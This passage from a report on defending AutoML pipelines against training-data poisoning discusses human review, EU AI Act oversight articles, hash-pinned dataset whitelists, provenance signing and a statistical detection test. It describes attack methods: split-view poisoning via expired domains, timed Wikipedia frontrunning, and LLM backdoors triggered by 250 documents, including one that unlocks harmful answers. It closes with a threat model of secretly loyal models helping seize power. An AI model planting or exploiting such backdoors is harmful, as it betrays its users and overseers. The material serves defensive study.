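More recent work has also focused on making AutoML easier to use and understand. *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management* (2025) had 15 people of varying technical ability complete standard tasks through a chat interface and by ordinary programming, to measure how accessible and effective the chat interface was. *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (2026) argues that people who receive an automatically built pipeline still need to understand what the software did and whether the result is valid. It cites ATMSeer, a tool that lets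 users watch and steer an AutoML search, as evidence that people benefit from seeing how the software compares candidates.

No one appears to have published an experiment in which people approve or reject the winner of a poisoned AutoML search, so it is unknown how often they would reject it.

### Is review worth the effort?

A limited review can still make an attack much harder. If an employee reliably catches wrong labels, the attacker has to use clean-label poisons, which take more work and fail more often. The dirty-label backdoors that Tajalli and colleagues planted in tables on Vertex AI worked at least 97% of the time, while MetaPoison's altered dog photos succeeded in just over 15% of attempts on Google's image service. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that forcing an attacker to keep the labels correct can greatly reduce the chance of success.

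People can also check information that the search doesn't use. A validation score doesn't show that 250 photos came from one new account, but an employee who sorts the uploads by seller would notice at once. A sudden jump in the number of rows labelled as fraud, or in the number of search options, is just as easy to spot. Software could flag all three automatically, but a person would still have to decide whether there was an innocent explanation.

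The shop only has to check what has changed since the last review, which makes the volume of data more manageable. If sellers add 1,000 photos a week, an employee could look at all of them in about an hour and a half. The list of configurations and the scoring rule change less often, and an employee could compare them with the last approved version and read only the few lines that differ. Comparing versions works less well for agents such as MLE-STAR, which write a new program for each task.

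The shop could also have employees judge the photos and code before they see the model's score, so that a good score doesn't influence them. It could occasionally plant harmless test cases, such as wrong labels or a duplicate option, and count how many the reviewers find. This would measure the recognition rate, which the shop would otherwise have to guess, but only for the kinds of tampering it thought to test.

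Clean-label poisons remain the hardest to catch. Even professional labellers could barely tell the altered images from ordinary ones, so looking for longer is unlikely to help much. Checking who supplied the photos may work better, but an attacker can spread a few dozen uploads over several ordinary-looking accounts. Zeng and colleagues therefore propose using software to find images that a model trained on the rest of the data predicts badly. In their tests, it selected completely clean subsets under a wide range of attacks. People could use such a tool to decide which photos to examine first.

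### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and education, as well as safety components of products such as machinery. A program that sorts product photos would probably not count as high-risk, but a company that used AutoML to build a tool for ranking job applicants would normally have to comply.

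Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting. As appropriate, they must enable the people in charge to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
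- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the law requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It allows some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

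These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and the later one covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

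Article 14 concerns the finished system in use, so it does not require a person to approve the training data, the search space or the winning model. An overseer could reverse a strange decision about one job applicant without discovering that a backdoor had caused it. Article 15 addresses poisoning more directly by requiring high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or pre-trained components. It does not specify whether people or software should carry out these measures.

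## What does a dataset whitelist guarantee?

A dataset whitelist guarantees only what the loading program checks. If the program checks only a dataset's name, an attacker can change the data behind that name. If it checks the exact contents, nobody can alter the data unnoticed after approval, but any poison already in the approved version will load every time.

### How a pipeline enforces the list

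Suppose the shop permits its own photo archive and one public collection, and a separate program, the loader, fetches all the data. A strict loader works in five steps:

1. The AutoML pipeline requests a dataset.
2. The loader refuses the request unless the dataset is on the list.
3. It copies the data into storage that the search can't read yet.
4. It calculates a cryptographic hash of the copy and compares it with the hash on the list.
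5. If the two match, it gives that copy to the search. Otherwise it stops the rebuild and alerts an employee.

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit code whether the file holds one photo or a million. Changing a single pixel changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. When data $x'$ arrives, the loader computes its hash $H(x')$ and accepts the data only if $H(x') = h$, where $h$ is the hash recorded at approval.

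The search has to train on the copy that the loader checked, because a second download could differ from the first. The hash has to cover the labels as well as the photos, since the relabelling attack described earlier doesn't change the photos. The loader must also be the pipeline's only way to get data. An agent such as MLE-STAR writes its own programs, and one of these could download a file directly, so the shop would have to block the agent's internet access except through the loader. Anyone who can edit the list can approve a poisoned dataset, so few people should have that permission.

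### Four kinds of entry

| Entry on the list | What the loader checks | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name or web address | That the request matches the list | A stranger's unlisted dataset, such as one planted for an agent to find | New content behind the same name or address |
| A trusted publisher | The publisher's account or digital signature | A dataset that someone else uploads under their own name | Poison from an insider, or from a thief who has the publisher's password or signing key |
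| An exact version, fixed by a hash | That the contents are identical to the approved version | Any later change, whoever makes it | Poison that was present at approval |
| An exact version whose content people or software also reviewed | That the contents are identical to the reviewed version | Any later change, and any poison the review recognised | Poison the review missed |

A whitelist entry for a publisher is weak if the loader recognises publishers only by account name and not by a signature, which is harder to fake. An attacker can sometimes register an abandoned account name, as Unit 42 showed with Hugging Face models.

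A matching hash proves that data hasn't changed since somebody approved it, but the data may already have been poisoned by then. If the shop approves 50,000 photos that include 250 altered ones, the hash will match every week and every search will train on the altered photos. Review reduces this risk but can't remove it, since professional labellers missed most images that an attacker had altered without changing the label. Fixing the version still makes a review more useful, because the pipeline loads the same photos that people examined. If a better detection tool appears next year, the shop can run it on the same files.

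### New content at an old address

Many large public image datasets contain only the images' web addresses, with captions or labels. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the maintainer published the list. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this delay. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy it and serve a different image at the old address. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the user receives a different image from the one the maintainer saw.

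They looked up every domain in ten datasets in 2022 and later added three datasets released in 2023. The table gives some of the results. Its download counts are minimum estimates.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% | 7 |
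| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | At least 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | At least 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | At least 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | At least 0.01% | 7 |

Older datasets tend to be easier to poison because more of their domains have expired, but new ones can be vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, cost no more than $60 a year.

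To estimate how often the datasets were downloaded, the team bought six expired domains from each of the original ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but their server returned only error messages.

The attacker in this scenario can change an image but not its caption, so the team tested whether changing images alone was enough to poison a model. They found suitable captions in LAION-400M, replaced 1,000 of the images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy, and trained a model on it. The poisoned model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of attempts. In a second test, the poison made a safety filter classify a chosen harmless image as obscene more than 90% of the time.

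Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already done this. They found one domain in CC-3M that had changed hands and served different images, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found no such case in LAION-400M, although they could inspect only a sample of its millions of changed images.

### Edits timed just before a snapshot

Other datasets are complete copies of a website at a given moment. Wikipedia forbids mass downloading from its live pages and offers regular snapshots instead. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before the snapshot program copies an article stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call timing an edit this way frontrunning.

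The attacker needs to know when the program will reach each article. For the English Wikipedia, it started on the 1st and 20th of each month and worked through the articles in a fixed order at a fairly steady speed. The previous snapshot therefore gives a good estimate:

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the time the new snapshot starts, $t_i$ is the time the program reaches article $i$, and the other two terms are the same times from the previous snapshot. Most estimates were right to within about half an hour. The team combined these estimates with 18 months of editing records, in which about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. They estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

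The researchers calculated these figures instead of carrying out the attack, because they considered it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia. They expect that limits on editing speed and bans would keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. On the other hand, the calculation allows only one attempt per article.

A hash can't stop frontrunning. The malicious edit is part of the official snapshot, so the file matches its published hash perfectly.

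### Fixes, and who adopted them

Carlini and colleagues recommend that maintainers defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of every image, and that users discard any image that doesn't match its hash. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets published hashes after the team contacted them. The team also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains. The three datasets from 2023 still had no hashes, although they came out after the first version of the paper.

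Publishing hashes achieves little if nobody checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but the researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one in each six that could verify them. The hashes must also cover the images themselves. LAION-5B came with hashes of each web address and caption, which would still match if an attacker replaced the image.

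Checking hashes can also discard a lot of good data. The team had kept the 3.3 million images that CC-3M pointed to in 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million of the addresses still worked, but only 1.1 million of the images were identical to the originals. A strict check would reject the other 1.8 million, many of which websites had resized or recompressed. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to have the same perceptual hash as the original.

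To counter frontrunning, the researchers suggest copying articles in random order. If the snapshot takes 24 hours and moderators need 2.5 hours on average to remove vandalism, a malicious edit has only about a 10% chance of being live when the program reaches the article. They also suggest holding each snapshot back and applying moderators' corrections before releasing it. They estimate that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits that moderators catch from 50% to 90%. Neither method stops an attacker who makes small changes that look valid to a moderator.

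### Signatures and provenance records

A loader that checks hashes needs a trustworthy source for them. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes VAMP, a Microsoft Research system that attaches a signed manifest to each dataset, program and model. The manifest is a small file that identifies the object and lists its hashes. The creator signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Before training, the user verifies the signatures and then checks that the data and software match the hashes.

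A manifest can also record a model's provenance by linking to the manifests of its training set, its validation set and any pretrained model it started from. If the shop later learned that its public collection contained poisoned data, it could follow these links to find every model that had used the collection. An attacker could set a signing computer's clock to a false time, so VAMP also enters manifests in a shared ledger that preserves the order in which they were published.

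Covering software is useful for AutoML because the shop could sign its scoring rule and list of configurations along with its photos. For large datasets, VAMP can store a separate hash for each chunk and check the chunks during training.

Stokes and colleagues assume that the computers running VAMP, the certificate system and the ledger are all secure. They describe a working web service but report no test in which attackers tried to bypass it. They limit their claim to one class of poisoning, in which someone alters data after its publisher has signed it.

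*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* argues that standard security procedures miss insiders, as well as attackers who use false credentials or imitate a trusted name in a dataset repository. Part of this argument applies to VAMP, although it isn't aimed at VAMP. A false name alone would fail VAMP's signature check, but an insider with a valid key, or anyone who stole the key, could sign poisoned data. A whitelist that also fixes the hash gives some protection, because the newly signed version won't load until somebody at the shop approves it.

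### Comparing a new version with a clean one

The same 2025 paper proposes the Conformal Separability Test, a statistical test for a dataset that was once clean but may since have been poisoned. The shop faces this situation when a publisher updates an approved collection. The test compares a model trained on the clean version with one trained on the new version.

For a photo $x$ and each possible label $y$, the test calculates how well the label fits according to each model. This figure, a p-value, is the share of reference examples that fit their own labels no better than $x$ fits $y$. A p-value near zero means the label looks very odd. The test then looks for a label that both models find acceptable:

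$$p_\cap(x) = \max_{y} \, \min\big(p_{\text{clean}}(x,y),\; p_{\text{new}}(x,y)\big)$$

If $p_\cap(x)$ is at or below a chosen threshold, the models have no acceptable label in common and the test flags the photo. Suppose a photo of a counterfeit charger contains a trigger. The clean model gives "unapproved electronics" a p-value of 0.60 and "approved electronics" 0.02. The model trained on the update gives "unapproved electronics" 0.01 and "approved electronics" 0.70. The lower p-value for each label is 0.01 and 0.02, respectively, and $p_\cap$ is the larger of these, 0.02. The test would flag the photo at a threshold of 0.05.

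The researchers used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, to test backdoors triggered by a small patch. They checked only items that had not been used in training. The table shows results for a threshold of 0.05.

| Dataset | Share of training images poisoned | Backdoor success | Poisoned items missed | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 68.95% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
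| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 97.57% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.002% | 1.54% | 99.7% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 87.77% | 27.5% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 99.98% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The test worked well against backdoors that almost always succeeded and less well against those that succeeded only some of the time. In the first row, the backdoor itself failed on some of the missed items, but that can explain at most 31 of the 48 percentage points. The poisoned shares may also understate how much data was poisoned, because the researchers seem to have chosen new images to poison in each pass through the data. If so, 0.002% of CIFAR-10 would mean one image per pass and up to 200 over the whole training run.

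The test also caught most successful clean-label attacks. The researchers trained 100 pairs of models with *Witches' Brew* poison in 1.1% of the images, and the attack succeeded 35% of the time. With a threshold of 0.15, the test missed 9% of the attacks and flagged 3% of clean items. But the test examined the target photo, which an attacker would normally submit only after the model is in service, so the result doesn't show that the shop could find the altered training photos before approving an update.

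The provable detection claimed in the paper's title depends heavily on how the paper defines an effective attack. An attack counts as effective only if the clean model rejects the attacker's label and the poisoned model accepts no other. The two models then accept no label in common, which is the condition the test checks for. The paper also proves that two independent clean datasets would rarely produce such a disagreement. The probability is at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^2$ for a threshold of $\epsilon$, or just under 10% at 0.05. The guarantee does not cover weaker attacks or attacks on the scoring code.

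The test's main practical limit is that it requires data known to be clean, and the paper doesn't establish how much is enough. If the shop's first approved version already contained the backdoor, both models would learn it and agree on the attacker's label. The test can therefore help keep a whitelist clean, but it can't show that the list was clean to begin with.

### How much can one bad source matter?

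In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether good data dilutes bad data when training language models, as an organization with many approved sources might hope. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion adjustable weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The backdoor worked if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

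With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a ready-made language model, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

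If this holds for a pipeline's models, the size of an approved source is a poor guide to its risk. A website that supplies 0.001% of the text could still hold 250 documents. Adding more sources may also increase the danger. Nobody knows how likely a source is to contain enough poison, but if each independently had a 1% chance, a list of 20 sources would have an 18% chance of including at least one bad source, and a list of 100 would have a 63% chance.

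Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German, and more complex ones might need more poison. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. They also did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a language model into a safe assistant.

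The experiments did not include image classifiers like the shop's. Carlini and colleagues found that poisoning 1,000 images out of 400 million was often enough for an attack to succeed, which suggests the same is true of models that learn from pictures and captions, but they did not vary the amount of clean data.

### Official advice and the EU AI Act

In NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues recommend that dataset providers publish cryptographic hashes and that users verify their downloads. They also warn that poison may be hard to find in a very large body of training data.

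In May 2025, the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published more detailed guidance, *AI Data Security*. It covers both split-view poisoning and frontrunning, and advises organisations to use reliable sources, track provenance, check data with hashes and authenticate changes with digital signatures. It also recommends keeping provenance records in a signed, append-only ledger. The guidance is not legally binding.

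Once the postponed rules apply, Article 10 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to manage their training, validation and test data properly, including where it comes from and how they collect, label and clean it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Article 15 will require measures against data poisoning where appropriate. Neither article mentions whitelists or hashes, so a provider can choose other methods. A list of approved names would do little by itself to satisfy Article 10, because it doesn't show how the data was collected or checked.

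### What a strict list costs

An approved version of a dataset becomes outdated as new data arrives. If the shop freezes its photo archive in January, a classifier rebuilt from it in June will not have been trained on photos of products launched in the spring. Approving a new version every month limits the delay but adds work and increases the risk of automation bias.

A strict list also leaves the search with less data, as the CC-3M figures show. The shop can avoid that particular loss by saving a copy of a collection when it approves it, so that later changes to other people's websites don't affect the data. This is practical for a few million images. Carlini and colleagues point out that storage costs, privacy and copyright often prevent maintainers of the largest datasets from distributing copies, and a company that keeps a copy would have to consider the same problems.

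Streams are the hardest case because nobody can approve the hash of a file that doesn't exist yet, and an antivirus maker can't wait for people to review every new sample. A whitelist can list the stream's source instead, but that is only the second kind of entry in the table above. For the shop, it would mean trusting every seller who has an account.

A compromise is to hold new data back before approving it in batches. The shop could keep each week's photos out of training for seven days, check the sellers and labels, and then record a hash of the approved batch so that later changes can be detected. The delay would give honest users time to report problems. It would probably catch less than a similar delay at Wikipedia, where many volunteers look for bad edits. It also wouldn't suit a malware detector that must learn about new threats quickly.

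### Recording everything that goes into training

A company that can't approve all its data in advance can at least record what it used. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, proposes that AI companies track all their training data in a tamper-proof way. The research organisation is concerned about much more powerful systems than the shop's classifier. It fears that an insider, a foreign government or an AI system could use poisoned data to make a future model secretly loyal to someone, and that the model could then help that person seize power.

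The record is one of three measures in the note's Plan A. The other two are to prevent anyone from swapping a widely used model for another, and to audit each model after training. A complete record would make it harder to slip in data that nobody knows about. The company could filter the recorded data before training, or save it to guide the audit.

Forethought expects that audits without such a record will eventually be insufficient, and suggests that companies may need to start building the necessary systems well before the danger arrives. These are judgements, and the note reports no experiments. Forethought also describes how an attacker with access to a partly trained model might get around the record by creating harmless-looking data designed for that model. The company would log this data like any other, so Forethought suggests accepting data created during training only after checking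 where it came from.

The proposal wasn't written for AutoML, but a small version would suit the shop. For each weekly rebuild, the shop could store a hash of every photo and label, the seller's account, the training and validation split, and the winning configuration. This wouldn't keep a poisoned photo out, but if an employee later discovered one, the shop could find every model trained on it, remove that seller's other photos, and rebuild from the last version without them.
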